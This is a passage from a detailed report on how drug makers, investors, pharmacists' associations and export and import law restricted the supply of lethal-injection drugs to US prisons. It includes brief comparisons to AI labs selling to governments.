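The Nevada Supreme Court never decided the question on appeal. Dozier died in prison in January 2019, and by October the state had no execution scheduled and its midazolam was three months from expiring. The court therefore cancelled the injunction and dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning that a decision would have no practical effect (*Order Dismissing Appeals*, FindLaw). It left Alvogen free to seek a new injunction if it needed one.

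In April 2020 the three companies settled. Nevada returned the drugs, which had expired, for a refund, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmakers drop lawsuit as Nevada returns unused execution drugs* (2020). The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that each side paid its own legal costs.

### Nebraska and the harm to a company's name

Within a month, Fresenius Kabi tried to repeat Alvogen's success. Nebraska planned to execute Carey Dean Moore on August 14, 2018, its first execution since 1997. The state had disclosed that the drugs would include cisatracurium and potassium chloride but had not named the makers. Fresenius Kabi said it had "grounds to believe" these two were its own, New Hampshire Public Radio (2018) reported. Its contracts allowed only authorised dealers to sell its products and barred them from supplying prisons, so it concluded that Nebraska must have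 obtained the drugs improperly. It sued in federal court on August 7.

The company had much less evidence than Alvogen. It had no purchase records to show who had sold the drugs or what the buyer had told the seller, and it had a week to find out.

To get an emergency order, a company must also show irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later payment could not make good. A drug maker can hardly point to lost sales, since a prison buys so little and has already paid, so the companies pointed to their reputations. In Nevada, Gonzalez accepted that the makers could lose sales, investors, recruits and licensing deals if they were linked with executions. In Arkansas, McKesson had argued that it would suffer if people believed its life-saving drugs were being used to kill.

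Nebraska's lawyers replied that Fresenius Kabi had brought the publicity on itself, because nobody had publicly connected the company with Moore's execution until it sued. When a state keeps the maker's name secret, a company that sues to protect its reputation reveals whose drug it is, while staying silent may have avoided any harm. The state's reply is less persuasive over a longer period, because the name may come out after the execution, when a court can no longer help.

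Judge Richard Kopf refused the order on August 10 and called the alleged injury "far too speculative". He also thought the public interest favored the state. Nebraska's legislature had abolished the death penalty and its voters had then restored it, and Kopf contrasted the will of the people with "corporate self-interest", Courthouse News reported. Moore had stopped fighting his execution, and Kopf said he would not let the company frustrate Moore's wishes, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Judge refuses to halt Nebraska's 1st execution since 1997* (2018). Dozier had also wanted to die, but the court in Nevada had still issued its order.

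Fresenius Kabi appealed, objecting that Kopf had treated its business concern as a ploy by death penalty opponents. The Eighth Circuit acknowledged in *Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC v. State of Nebraska* (2018) that the company took no position on capital punishment, but on August 13 it upheld Kopf's ruling. The lack of irreparable harm was enough to defeat the company's request, so the judges did not need to decide whether Nebraska had obtained the drugs improperly. The company decided not to go to the US Supreme Court, KSCJ reported, and Nebraska executed Moore on August 14.

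| Lawsuit | Main claims | Temporary order? | Execution prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson v. Arkansas, 2017 | Sale obtained by deception or mistake; return of property | Yes, twice, but neither lasted more than a few days | No; Arkansas used the drug in four executions |
| Alvogen v. Nevada, 2018 | Return of property; unlawful supply of a controlled substance | Yes, in July and September | Yes, Scott Dozier's |
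| Hikma and Sandoz v. Nevada, 2018 | Misuse of drugs that Nevada obtained improperly | No | No |
| Fresenius Kabi v. Nebraska, 2018 | Drugs obtained improperly, against the maker's contracts with its dealers | No | No |

### Giving a drug back and being ordered not to use it

Missouri returned its propofol without a court order, once keeping it had become embarrassing and because the state had more. Arkansas had no other vecuronium and a full schedule of executions, which gave it a strong reason to break its promise to McKesson to return the drug. A company that wants a drug back voluntarily needs leverage that matters more to the state than the drug does. Fresenius Kabi could at least point to a shortage that would reach Missouri's own hospitals. McKesson's only leverage was the purchase price, which it refunded before it had the drug back.

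A court order can bind a state that refuses to cooperate, but the company has to identify its own drug and persuade a judge before the execution, which Alvogen had four days to do. Higher courts must then leave the order in place, and Arkansas's Supreme Court lifted one in less than a week. The order also covers only that company's product, so a state with a second supplier can switch. Gonzalez's ruling stopped Dozier's execution because Nevada had no other sedative to use.

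Missouri's vials left the prison, whereas Gonzalez banned the use of Nevada's midazolam but did not make the state hand it over. Nevada kept the drug for almost two years. The delay helped Alvogen because every month of appeals used up some of the drug's shelf life. The state complained in its petition that it might win the case and still have nothing to inject. Delay worked against McKesson because, with no order in force, Arkansas could use the vecuronium long before any court decided who was entitled to it.

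A company can demand its drug back or sue only if it finds out that a prison has the drug. The Nevada Attorney General's Office told the state's Supreme Court that the prison service would not have revealed Alvogen's name without the ACLU's lawsuit and the hurried order that followed. If a secrecy law had kept those purchase records closed, Alvogen would have had nothing to take to court before July 11.

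## Investors, campaigners and pharmacists: what made companies refuse

Drug companies objected to the use of their drugs in executions long before they limited sales to prevent it. In December 2001 Abbott Laboratories, which then sold thiopental as Pentothal, said it had asked prison services not to use the drug for capital punishment. Hospira made a similar objection in March 2010. Both statements appear in Reprieve's *Exposing the myth of the "humane execution"*. Neither company announced any limit on sales at the time. Lundbeck announced limits in 2011, followed by Hospira in 2013 and Mylan, a large maker of generic drugs, in 2015. Campaigners and investors had been pressing all three, so it is hard to tell whose pressure mattered.

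### Reprieve brings Lundbeck a plan

Maya Foa of Reprieve began tracing execution drugs in 2010. In 2011 she found that Lundbeck was the only company with FDA approval to sell pentobarbital in the United States. Making this public caused a scandal in Denmark, according to CBS News' *Meet the woman behind a shortage of execution drugs*.

Lundbeck at first said it could do nothing short of withdrawing the drug, which epilepsy patients needed. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lundbeck U-turn in execution drug row* records that the company also dismissed the idea of making distributors sign agreements about the end user, but that three months later its chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, met Reprieve to discuss the options. Reprieve's Maya Foa had designed a distribution system from methods that drug companies already used. In Harris's *Interview with Maya Foa (Reprieve)* (2023), she recalled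 that Lundbeck's communications man said it was impossible and that Wiinberg asked him why. This is her own account, given twelve years later, but Lundbeck said in August 2011 that outside experts and human rights advocates had suggested many of the remedies it considered.

Reprieve then offered the same help to other companies. Its model terms included limits on resale and checks on buyers like those described earlier, and let the maker keep legal control of the drug until it reached an approved user. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* offered confidential advice and warned that prisons would turn to the few makers still selling freely. Each company that restricted its sales therefore put more pressure on the others. Reprieve also pointed to the lawsuit that a prisoner's family had brought against Hospira after an execution in Ohio.

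Companies that cooperated got some good publicity. Reprieve gave Lundbeck an award for ethical leadership, and a letter in *The Lancet* called its response "truly exemplary" and criticised Hospira, according to Scrip's *Pancuronium pandemonium as doctors slam Hospira for execution injections*.

### Lundbeck's shareholders

In May 2011 the Danish pension fund Unipension sold its entire holding in Lundbeck, worth 40 million kroner (€5.4 million). It complained that the company had failed to engage in a "genuine dialogue", Reprieve (2011) reported. ATP, Denmark's largest pension scheme, kept its shares and asked for clarification. Reprieve also suggested that Norway's state pension fund, which held 0.68 percent of Lundbeck (about $25 million), might have questions. Lundbeck announced its controls on July 1, within two months of the sale.

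Foa told the pensions magazine IPE that investors had been "a crucial factor", but Wiinberg said in Gabbatt and Batty's *Danish firm Lundbeck to stop US jails using drug for lethal injections* (2011), "I have not experienced any pressure from our shareholders." Both had a motive for what they said, since Reprieve wanted to warn other companies and Lundbeck wanted to seem to have acted on principle. Lundbeck's investor relations officer told IPE that foreign shareholders had shown almost no interest but that the company took account of the views of ATP and other pension funds.

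The ownership figures support Wiinberg. The Lundbeck Foundation held 70 percent of the shares, according to Lundbeck's annual report for 2011, so the other shareholders could not outvote it. Judging by the value of Norway's stake, Unipension had owned about 0.2 percent. Selling shares also takes no money from the company, because another investor buys them. A sale can push down the share price, but one this small mostly just embarrasses the company.

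On May 17, a Social Democrat in the Danish parliament also asked the foreign minister whether the government found Lundbeck's role acceptable (Folketing, 2011). In June, five doctors writing in *The Lancet* on behalf of 58 others said they were "appalled" at the company's inaction, according to *Lundbeck Urged to Do More to Stop Drug's Use in U.S. Executions* (2011).

### Selling shares or staying to argue

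Investors disagreed about whether to sell their shares. In March 2013 the Danish doctors' pension fund, Lægernes Pensionskasse, sold its €6.4 million holding in Hospira because the company would not answer its questions. The Dutch civil servants' fund ABP kept its €4 million holding and negotiated through its asset manager. Hospira then agreed to change its distribution system so that potassium chloride would no longer go to American prisons. The head of the Danish fund called this "surprising" and said the fund would reconsider its sale, IPE reported. ABP took the result as evidence for talking rather than blacklisting, though Hospira had just lost the Danish fund as a shareholder over the same issue.

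Mylan resisted pressure for longer. In September 2014 Alabama added rocuronium bromide, a paralytic, to its execution protocol. According to Reprieve, Mylan was the only approved maker without restrictions on the drug (Ward, 2014, *Mylan faces investor pressures over use of drugs in US executions*). Reprieve alerted the German asset manager DJE Kapital, which sold its whole stake of about $70 million that month. DJE's managing director, Jens Erhardt, told NBC News that holding such shares would cause "problems with our clients". In October Foa spent a week in New York urging American investors to press the company, but Mylan still announced no restrictions.

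Mylan then moved its headquarters to the Netherlands for tax reasons, which allowed critics to file complaints against it there. In March 2015 Bart Stapert, a Dutch lawyer with experience of death penalty cases, filed one under the guidelines for multinational companies issued by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An office in the Dutch foreign ministry mediates such complaints but cannot order a company to do anything. Mylan replied that the measures Stapert wanted were beyond its control, according to the OECD's *Mylan N.V. and an individual, Mr. Bart Stapert*. Meanwhile, Dutch ministers wanted European export controls to cover Mylan's trade in rocuronium between India and the United States, according to a record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

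ABP also held €25 million of Mylan shares in 2014, but this time talking to the company did not work. The Death Penalty Information Center reported that ABP sold shares during nine months of discussions and sold the last €9 million in August 2015, after learning that Virginia's prison service had Mylan's rocuronium in stock. PGGM, which manages the Dutch healthcare workers' pension fund, kept talking to Mylan.

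At the end of September, Mylan said its contracts would bar distributors from selling its products for lethal injections. It also demanded its drug back from Virginia, which had ignored its requests for assurances. The announcement came a year after DJE's sale and about a month after ABP's. PGGM claimed a success, though Mylan did not credit any one party, according to IPE.

Stapert's complaint remained useful after Mylan made its promise, because it led an outside body to check whether the company kept its word. Few drug makers had such a check. The two sides met under the Dutch office's supervision that November and reached an agreement in April 2016. The office checked again in September 2017 and found that Mylan had carried out the agreement in full. Foa's *Dealing with medicines misuse in execution by lethal injection* explains that the office also advised all drug makers to check their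 sales data every month or two. Hands Off Cain's *OECD* (2016) reported that Alabama still used rocuronium to execute Christopher Brooks in January 2016. The state could have bought the drug before Mylan's promise or from another maker.

### New York asks Pfizer for a report

The New York State Common Retirement Fund, one of the largest pension funds in the United States, pushed two other companies into imposing controls by threatening to propose shareholder resolutions, according to The New York Times' *Pfizer Blocks the Use of Its Drugs in Executions* (2016). Any shareholder with a modest stake can propose a resolution for all shareholders to vote on at the annual meeting.

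On November 9, 2015, the fund submitted a resolution to Pfizer, in which it held 19.3 million shares, well under one percent of the company. Arkansas had recently bought potassium chloride made by Hospira, Pfizer's new subsidiary, for use in executions. The fund asked Pfizer to report on how it would fix the flaws in Hospira's distribution system, and offered to withdraw the resolution if Pfizer agreed.

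Pfizer instead asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to let it leave the resolution off the ballot. In letters published by the SEC (2016), Pfizer argued that how it sold its drugs was ordinary business for managers to decide, that it already had a policy, and that lethal injection had received only "sporadic attention" as a public issue. The SEC's staff accepted the ordinary business argument on March 1, 2016, so shareholders never voted on the resolution.

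Ten weeks later Pfizer announced the terms described earlier. Its previous policy had stopped Hospira and its distributors from selling directly to prison hospitals. The new terms also covered resale and government buyers, and came much closer to what the fund wanted. Reprieve's *Drug sales to American executioners blocked* credits the fund with a part in the decision. The fund could not have forced that decision, because Pfizer had already avoided a vote, but the dispute had drawn attention to a policy that was not working.

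The fund tried again in 2017 with McKesson, the wholesaler that had sold Pfizer's vecuronium to Arkansas. On March 28 McKesson told the SEC that its distribution of such drugs was ordinary business. On April 14 it told an Arkansas court that the planned executions would cause it "grave reputational harm". The fund's lawyer quoted that statement to the SEC, but the staff still sided with McKesson (letters published by the SEC, 2017).

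According to the fund lawyer's summary of McKesson's court complaint, the company first asked Arkansas in July 2016 to return the vecuronium, because Pfizer, the manufacturer, had inquired about the sale. Pfizer was therefore checking on at least one wholesaler within about two months of announcing its terms. McKesson also told the court that drug makers opposed to executions might stop doing business with it if their drugs were used in them. The risk of losing other suppliers gave McKesson a reason to keep its promise to Pfizer.

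### The pharmacists' associations

As manufacturers restricted their sales, states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix a drug to order from raw ingredients. On March 24, 2015, the International Academy of Compounding Pharmacists discouraged its members from preparing or supplying drugs for executions. It blamed the problem on manufacturers that had "unilaterally decided to stop selling them".

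The American Pharmacists Association, with 62,000 members, followed on March 30. Its policy discourages taking part in executions as "fundamentally contrary to the role of pharmacists as providers of health care" (*APhA House of Delegates Adopts Policy Discouraging Pharmacist Participation in Execution*, 2015). According to the Protection of Conscience Project, since 1985 the association had opposed any law requiring or forbidding pharmacists to take part. It kept that position, so it was advising its members to refuse without asking governments to make them. In June ASHP (2015), which represents pharmacists in hospitals and health systems, went further and said that pharmacists should not participate.

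Guidance from the pharmacists' associations was not binding. Watson (2015) noted in *Pharmacists' group discourages providing execution drugs* that the American Pharmacists Association has no legal power to stop its members from selling execution drugs. A year later, Georgia, Missouri and Texas had all obtained pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, while other states told The New York Times that they could not find a willing supplier. The associations may have made the search harder, but a state needs only one pharmacy to agree. A small private pharmacy also has no pension funds among its shareholders, and it has little to fear from bad publicity if the state keeps its name secret.

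### How little it cost to refuse

At the price Ohio paid in 2011, the pentobarbital for all 43 American executions of 2012 would have cost about $93,000. Lundbeck's revenue in 2011 was 16 billion kroner, or roughly $3 billion. Refusing to supply executions therefore cost Lundbeck almost nothing in sales, as long as it could keep supplying hospitals. Reprieve's plan mattered because it let Lundbeck do both. Without the plan, Lundbeck had thought it must either tolerate executions or take a medicine away from patients.

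Foa writes openly that companies had a "commercial imperative" to oppose the use of their drugs in executions, because supplying executions, even unknowingly, could lead to lawsuits, bad press and the loss of major shareholders. AI labs may face a harder choice because their government contracts are much larger.

Mylan took a year to refuse, although it had little to lose by refusing. New contracts and checks take work, and doing nothing is easier until someone connects the company with an execution. Investors helped to make that connection public. They probably hastened decisions that most companies would have reached anyway, because several had other reasons to act. Par acted once a state had picked its drug, and Fresenius Kabi feared European export limits. Hospira had abandoned thiopental in 2011 after Italy demanded guarantees about its use.

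Mylan is the strongest evidence that investors played a decisive role, because its promise came so soon after ABP divested. But that summer Mylan also faced Stapert's complaint, pressure from Dutch ministers and the discovery of its drug in Virginia. Investors seem to have had less influence on whether Pfizer objected than on how well it enforced its objection.

### The "guerilla war" objection

On April 29, 2015, the US Supreme Court heard argument in *Glossip v. Gross*. Oklahoma prisoners were challenging the use of midazolam, which they said might not keep them unconscious. Justice Samuel Alito replied that states could carry out executions painlessly if opponents were not waging "a guerilla war against the death penalty" by cutting off better drugs. He said those opponents were free to persuade legislatures to abolish the punishment or to ask the Court to overrule it. Justice Antonin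 Scalia added that abolitionists had made the reliable drugs unobtainable and now wanted the Court to reject what was left. The exchange appears in The Marshall Project's *A Death Penalty Case, or Just Bullying?* (2015).

Foa has used the same phrase, telling Harris that a problem like the death penalty calls for an oblique approach or "guerilla warfare". Alito's complaint has some force. Voters and legislators in Oklahoma had chosen to keep the death penalty, and a campaign run from London had not won them over but had made executions harder to carry out. Prisoners may also have suffered as a result, because some states replaced pentobarbital with drugs less likely to keep them unconscious.

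A law that permits executions, however, did not oblige any private company to sell Oklahoma the drugs, and campaigners could lawfully try to persuade companies to refuse. David Muhlhausen of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused Pfizer of "caving in to special interest groups" and argued that its policy harmed the public. But he conceded to The New York Times that companies have a right to choose how their products are used.

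That answers the charge against the companies, but the Court had to decide what the shortage meant for the prisoners. Their lawyer, Robin Konrad, argued that it had no bearing on whether midazolam was good enough. *Justices Alito and Scalia Liken Death Penalty Opponents to Terrorists* (2015) adds that the campaigners were not the prisoners' agents, so there was no reason to hold the prisoners responsible for the campaigners' actions. It compares Alito's position to a government's refusal to pay ransom for fear of encouraging more kidnappings. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that Oklahoma had other methods, including the firing squad, and did not have to use a drug that might leave a prisoner paralysed and in agony. The Court ruled for Oklahoma in June 2015.

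## Foreign suppliers, export bans and import law

Governments could forbid a shipment, while investors and campaigners could only persuade a company to refuse it. From 2010, several governments helped to keep thiopental, the anaesthetic in the old three-drug protocol, out of American prisons, though the United States joined them only because a court ordered it to.

### Hospira's Italian factory

Hospira's thiopental began to run short in 2009 because of problems at its raw-material suppliers, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Hospira kills production of death-row drug, Pentothal* (2011). The company later decided to move production from North Carolina to a more modern plant at Liscate, near Milan. Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011) reported that Hospira hoped to restart production in the winter of 2010–11. Meanwhile, the shortage forced some states to put executions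 on hold.

Italy's parliament required Hospira to ensure that any thiopental it made at Liscate went to patients and never to executions. The company talked to the Italian authorities for about a month and consulted its wholesalers. It concluded that it could not stop other suppliers from selling the drug to prisons, as *Lack of lethal injection drug means Florida must develop new execution procedure* recounts. On January 21, 2011, it gave up thiopental altogether. A spokesman quoted in Bioscience Technology's *US company stops making key death penalty drug* (2011) said Hospira could not risk being held liable in Italy if someone diverted the drug.

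In *Excellent Decision by Hospira to Cease Production of Sodium Thiopental* (2011), Sergio D'Elia, secretary of the Italian campaign group Hands Off Cain, said the group would have settled for a commitment to keep Italian thiopental out of prisons and to write "medical purposes only" into the sales contracts. Hospira said the authorities wanted it to control the drug all the way to the final user. Lundbeck announced a system of that kind less than six months later, but would not call it a guarantee. Hospira could probably have done more than it said it could, but it was right that it could not promise success.

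American patients also lost the drug. By April 2017, no company was selling FDA-approved thiopental in the United States for any use (FDA, 2017). Italy's condition disrupted the medical supply, which an execution boycott is supposed to leave alone.

The Justice Department's *Restoring and Strengthening the Federal Death Penalty* (2026) blames the end of production on pressure from a foreign government, which is only partly right. Production had stopped before Italy became involved, and the Italian condition kept it from starting again.

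The federal government announced in 2011 that it could no longer buy thiopental, and it executed nobody until July 2020. The shortage can't explain all of that delay, because many states had quickly switched to pentobarbital. The Justice Department conceded in the same report that it had not made executions a priority.

### From a London driving school to Arizona

While waiting for Hospira, several states bought thiopental from Dream Pharma, a small wholesaler that shared premises in west London with a driving school. Archimedes Pharma, another British company, had prepared the drug from unfinished thiopental made in Austria. Neither company had registered with the FDA. *Cook v. Food & Drug Administration*, a 2013 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., describes the supply chain.

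Arizona used British thiopental to execute Jeffrey Landrigan on October 26, 2010. A federal judge had halted the execution because the state withheld information about the drug's origin that she needed to judge its safety. The US Supreme Court lifted her order by five votes to four, on the ground that nothing in the record showed the foreign drug to be unsafe, though the record was thin because Arizona had withheld that information.

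Prisons sometimes lost track of the drugs they bought. Patricia Zettler, a law professor quoted in *FDA to Follow DOJ Memo on Limiting its Regulation of Execution Drugs* (Brennan, 2019), said some of Dream Pharma's thiopental went missing from San Quentin prison in California. At least one shipment ended up at a pharmacy in Georgia.

### What Europe put on its list

Britain's business secretary, Vince Cable, at first refused to restrict exports of thiopental because it was a medicine. Reprieve backed a court challenge on behalf of a prisoner in Tennessee, and at the end of November 2010 Cable reversed his decision and required exporters to get a licence to send thiopental to the United States. By then it was known that British thiopental was going there only for executions, so a restriction would not deprive any American patient. In April 2011 Britain extended the control to pentobarbital,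 pancuronium bromide and potassium chloride.

A 2005 European Union regulation on trade in goods for torture and execution banned the export of electric chairs and lethal injection machines, but it did not cover the drugs. An amendment that took effect on December 21, 2011 extended the regulation to a group of barbiturates, including thiopental and pentobarbital. Regulation 2019/125 later replaced the 2005 text and its amendments with a single law.

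| Goods | Rule for exports under Regulation 2019/125 |
|---|---|
| Gallows, guillotines, electric chairs, gas chambers and automatic injection machines designed for executions | Banned, except for display in a museum |
| Thiopental, pentobarbital, amobarbital and secobarbital, and products containing them | Exporter needs a licence |
| Propofol, midazolam, paralytics and potassium chloride | Not listed, so no licence needed under this law |

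National authorities decide on the licences and must refuse one if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the drug might be used for capital punishment, even without proof that a prison has ordered it. When a manufacturer wants to sell to a foreign distributor, the authority examines their contract and the steps both are taking to keep the drug out of executions. Exporters can use a general licence, without applying separately, for countries that have made a binding international commitment against the death penalty, which the United States has not done.

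This made restricted distribution, previously voluntary, close to a condition of selling in America for European makers of barbiturates. The test is also easier to meet than Italy's, because a company has to show that it took sensible precautions, whereas Hospira believed Italy would hold it liable for anything others did with the drug.

The regulation applies only to goods leaving the EU. Lundbeck was Danish, but its pentobarbital came from an American factory, so Danish officials had no shipment to refuse. The regulation could still affect an unlisted drug, because the EU might add it to the list. Fresenius Kabi fought so hard to stop Missouri from using propofol in an execution because it feared the EU would do that.

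### Harris Pharma

Europe's controls did not cover India. Nebraska had found a source there by January 2011, according to Fierce Pharma's *Thiopental shortage to linger with Hospira's exit*. Later that year the state bought more thiopental from Chris Harris, a middleman in Kolkata who traded as Harris Pharma. The Swiss manufacturer, Naari, protested that it had given Harris the vials as samples for medical use in Zambia. It asked Nebraska to send them back, but the state kept them until they expired.

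The state nevertheless returned to Harris in 2015, paying $54,400 for thiopental and pancuronium bromide. It received neither the thiopental nor a refund. A state that buys from an obscure foreign dealer risks being cheated, and it is unlikely to get much help when the import is illegal.

### The FDA loses its discretion

American law made the import illegal, but the FDA at first chose not to enforce it. The agency detained Dream Pharma's first two shipments, then released them after state officials explained what the drug was for. In 2011 it announced that, in deference to law enforcement, it would let thiopental for executions through without review. Death row prisoners in Arizona, California and Tennessee sued.

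The FDA relied on *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), another case brought by death row prisoners. The Supreme Court held in that case that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and the FDA argued that it likewise had discretion over whether to turn away a shipment.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the statute on imports is more specific. It requires the FDA to sample and examine drugs made in unregistered factories. A drug that appears to be unapproved or misbranded "shall be refused admission", and any drug from an unregistered factory counts as misbranded. The judges read "shall" as an order. They pointed out that Congress had written an exception for goods that the importer could bring into compliance, for instance by relabelling them, and that the exception would be unnecessary if refusal were optional. The FDA had already conceded that the British thiopental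 appeared to be an unapproved drug, so on this reading it had to refuse the drug entry.

The FDA warned that it could not act on every suspected violation among the 21 million import lines it oversees each year. It also pointed out that it sometimes admits unapproved foreign drugs to relieve a shortage. The court answered that the duty to take samples covered only unregistered factories, and that the FDA could address shortages in other ways, such as admitting a foreign drug for investigational use. By its own figures, the agency had used controlled imports in only 5 percent of the shortages it studied.

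In *Beaty v. FDA* (2012), the lower court had permanently barred the FDA from admitting foreign thiopental that appeared to be unapproved or misbranded, and had ordered the agency to demand the return of what the states already held. The appeals court upheld the ban but cancelled the recall, because the six states with stocks had not been parties to the case. Like Lundbeck's new terms in 2011, the ruling did not affect drugs that prisons already had. The Drug Enforcement Administration had seized Georgia's supply in March 2011 over questions about how the state had imported it.

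### Seized at the airport

Texas and Arizona tried again to import thiopental in July 2015. Federal officials seized Texas's 1,000 vials at a Houston airport, according to The Texas Tribune's *In a nod to Texas, U.S. Department of Justice says FDA can't* (2019). They detained Arizona's shipment on August 5. JURIST's *FDA prevents lethal injection drug shipment to Texas* (2017) noted that Texas law let the prison service conceal its supplier. Journalists still linked the shipments to Harris Pharma.

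The labels on Arizona's vials read "For law enforcement purpose only" and gave no directions for use. A drug needs approval if experts do not generally recognise it as safe and effective for the uses "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in its labelling. Arizona argued that its drug did not need approval because the label specified no use. The FDA consulted a 1940 dictionary and replied that to suggest something can mean merely to hint at it, and that the label hinted at lethal injection. On Arizona's reading, an importer could have avoided the approval system by leaving off the instructions.

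In January 2017 Texas sued the FDA for taking too long to decide whether to allow its import of an execution drug. The Texas Tribune's *FDA officially bans Texas' attempted import of execution drugs* (2017) reported that the state claimed the import was legal because the drug was for law enforcement. *Texas Department of Criminal Justice Challenges FDA Thiopental Sodium Import Prohibition* (Karst, 2017) reported that the FDA refused both shipments on April 20 and that Texas amended its lawsuit to challenge the refusal. The drugs had to be returned to the supplier or destroyed.

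Although President Trump supports the death penalty, his administration blocked the drugs three months after he took office, according to BuzzFeed's *Trump administration blocks shipment of illegal execution*. The FDA said that the injunction left it no choice and that it did not wish to interfere with lawful executions.

### The Justice Department's 2019 opinion

Two years later, Steven Engel, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote *Whether the Food and Drug Administration Has Jurisdiction over Articles* (2019), an opinion that binds federal agencies. He conceded that an execution drug literally meets the statute's definition of a drug, since it is meant to affect the functions of the body, but concluded that the FDA had no authority over it.

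Engel based his argument on a 2000 Supreme Court ruling that the FDA could not regulate tobacco as a drug. The Court reasoned that tobacco could never be "safe" in the sense the law requires, so the FDA would have had to ban it, yet Congress had passed other laws on the assumption that it would stay on sale. Engel applied the same reasoning to execution drugs. No one could show that they were safe for the prisoner, and Congress had repeatedly authorised the death penalty, which presupposes some lawful means of carrying it out. He argued that a product's status can depend on its purpose, because the FDA already regulates treadmills sold for therapy but not those sold for exercise.

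Zettler told Brennan that this stretched common sense. She pointed to the drugs vets use to put animals down, which the FDA has regulated for decades and sometimes approved. Her example is awkward for Engel because it suggests that a drug can pass the FDA's tests even though its purpose is to kill. He replied in a footnote that euthanasia has long been part of veterinary practice, while executions have never been part of medicine.

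His argument from Congress's intentions does not depend on the animals, but it has a different weakness, which is that refusing one unapproved import does not abolish the death penalty. The FDA had told Arizona that it would still admit foreign thiopental that was approved and properly labeled, and that the injunction did not require it to act against thiopental sold within the country.

The opinion changed little in practice. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Department of Justice Asserts That Food and Drug Administration Lacks Jurisdiction*, the FDA said it would follow Engel's conclusion as far as the *Beaty* injunction allowed, and the Justice Department did not try to have the injunction lifted at the time.

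Federal judges then rejected the argument when the government used it to defend its own executions. On November 18, 2020, the D.C. Circuit held in *In re Federal Bureau of Prisons' Execution Protocol Cases* that its earlier rulings, including *Cook*, had already settled that drug law applies to execution drugs. Federal prisons were therefore breaking the law by using pentobarbital without a prescription. But the court refused to stop the executions, because the prisoners had not shown that the missing prescription would cause them irreparable harm. The government executed Orlando Hall, one of those prisoners, the next day.

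The injunction still appears to be in force in 2026, so the FDA must keep refusing unapproved foreign thiopental whatever Engel concluded. The injunction mentions no other drug, so if a state imported unapproved pentobarbital, the FDA could follow the 2019 opinion and let it in. Prisoners would then have to sue again, with *Cook* as their precedent. Such a case is possible because President Trump ordered the attorney general in January 2025 to ensure that states have enough drugs for lethal injection. But states have less need to import now that they can get pentobarbital made to order in the United States.

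### A border rule compared with a contract

In the disputes over Missouri's propofol and Arkansas's vecuronium, the state had the drug and the company had to ask for it back. At the border, the states had to ask. Customs officers held the thiopental for about twenty months while Texas and Arizona argued for its release, and the delay did the federal government no harm. The officers could also easily tell what the drug was for, since Arizona's boxes carried the prison service's name.

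Export and import rules also bind companies that have made no promises. Dream Pharma and Harris were middlemen with no stake in a manufacturer's reputation, and a manufacturer that had no contract with them would have struggled to sue them. An export licence requirement applies to every seller in the country. Prisoners could also sue to enforce the American import rule, whereas only Lundbeck could have enforced Akorn's promise about Nembutal.

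But a government can choose not to enforce its own rule unless a court orders it to. The FDA allowed imports of thiopental until prisoners sued, and the Justice Department later tried to restore that policy. A private company, by contrast, can keep its contract terms when the administration changes.

Export bans and import law also apply only to goods that cross a border. Italy, Britain and the EU could restrict the drug because it had to leave their territory. When an American AI lab sells to the US government, the product need not pass through another country, so no foreign government can hold it back. Prisons could likewise avoid border rules by buying from American suppliers. Texas never got its 1,000 vials, but it kept executing prisoners with pentobarbital from American compounding pharmacies.

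## New domestic suppliers and the laws that hide them

The longest-lasting workaround has been to have the drug made to order inside the United States. States turned to compounding pharmacies for pentobarbital in about 2013, as their old stock was expiring, and some still relied on small domestic suppliers in late 2026. Legislatures helped by passing secrecy laws that hide the identities of suppliers and of the people who carry out executions.

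### A pharmacy near San Antonio

Rite-Away Pharmacy, in a suburb of San Antonio, made injectable pentobarbital for Texas from 2019 until at least late 2023, according to NPR's *Unmarked cars and secret orders* (2024). A state employee asked the pharmacist whether the pharmacy would make the drug, and Rite-Away agreed. State employees then delivered the active ingredient by hand, in cars that looked like their own, as a powder in a bag with a photocopied label. The pharmacist filled in the controlled-substance forms, then mixed the powder with water, alcohol and another liquid in the sterile room, about ten bottles at a time. Only the owner and a few colleagues knew. The pharmacist assumed the state had bought the powder from a chemical company.

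Texas had in effect split a drug maker's work between two companies, one selling the ingredient and the other mixing it. An approved maker's restrictions apply to the vials it sells, but Rite-Away had no contract with the maker and didn't need its vials. Pentobarbital is also too old to be under patent, so no company could object on patent grounds to others making it.

A drug manufacturer must convince the FDA that its product is safe and effective, and must run its factory to federal manufacturing standards. A compounding pharmacy that fills prescriptions for individual patients is exempt from both requirements, and the state's pharmacy board does most of the inspecting. The exemption was designed for people who can't take the standard product, for instance because they are allergic to an ingredient, and not for executions.

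Lighter oversight matters more for an injection than for a pill, because any contamination goes straight into a vein. The FDA has reported finding toaster ovens used for sterilisation and pet beds near sterile areas at some compounding pharmacies. Texas's pharmacy board cited Rite-Away more than a dozen times in a decade, partly for failing to keep its facilities clean and sterile. The pharmacist told NPR that he had made the execution drugs carefully.

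Compounded drugs also expire sooner than manufactured ones, so Texas tests the potency of old vials and relabels them with later dates. The state began extending the dates when many pharmacies refused to supply it, according to a summary of The Texas Tribune's *Texas executes Robert Fratta after high courts reject challenges to expired lethal*. Fratta's lawyers argued that the state did the tests incorrectly, but the courts let Texas use the drug, and the state executed him in January 2023 (The Texas Tribune, 2023).

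### Thirty refusals in Alabama

The Death Penalty Information Center found that Alabama's prison service contacted about 30 compounding pharmacies for execution drugs and all refused. One pharmacist, Donnie Calhoun, said, "The last thing I want to do is help someone die." A Virginia pharmacist who turned down a request from the attorney general's office said that no one would do it.

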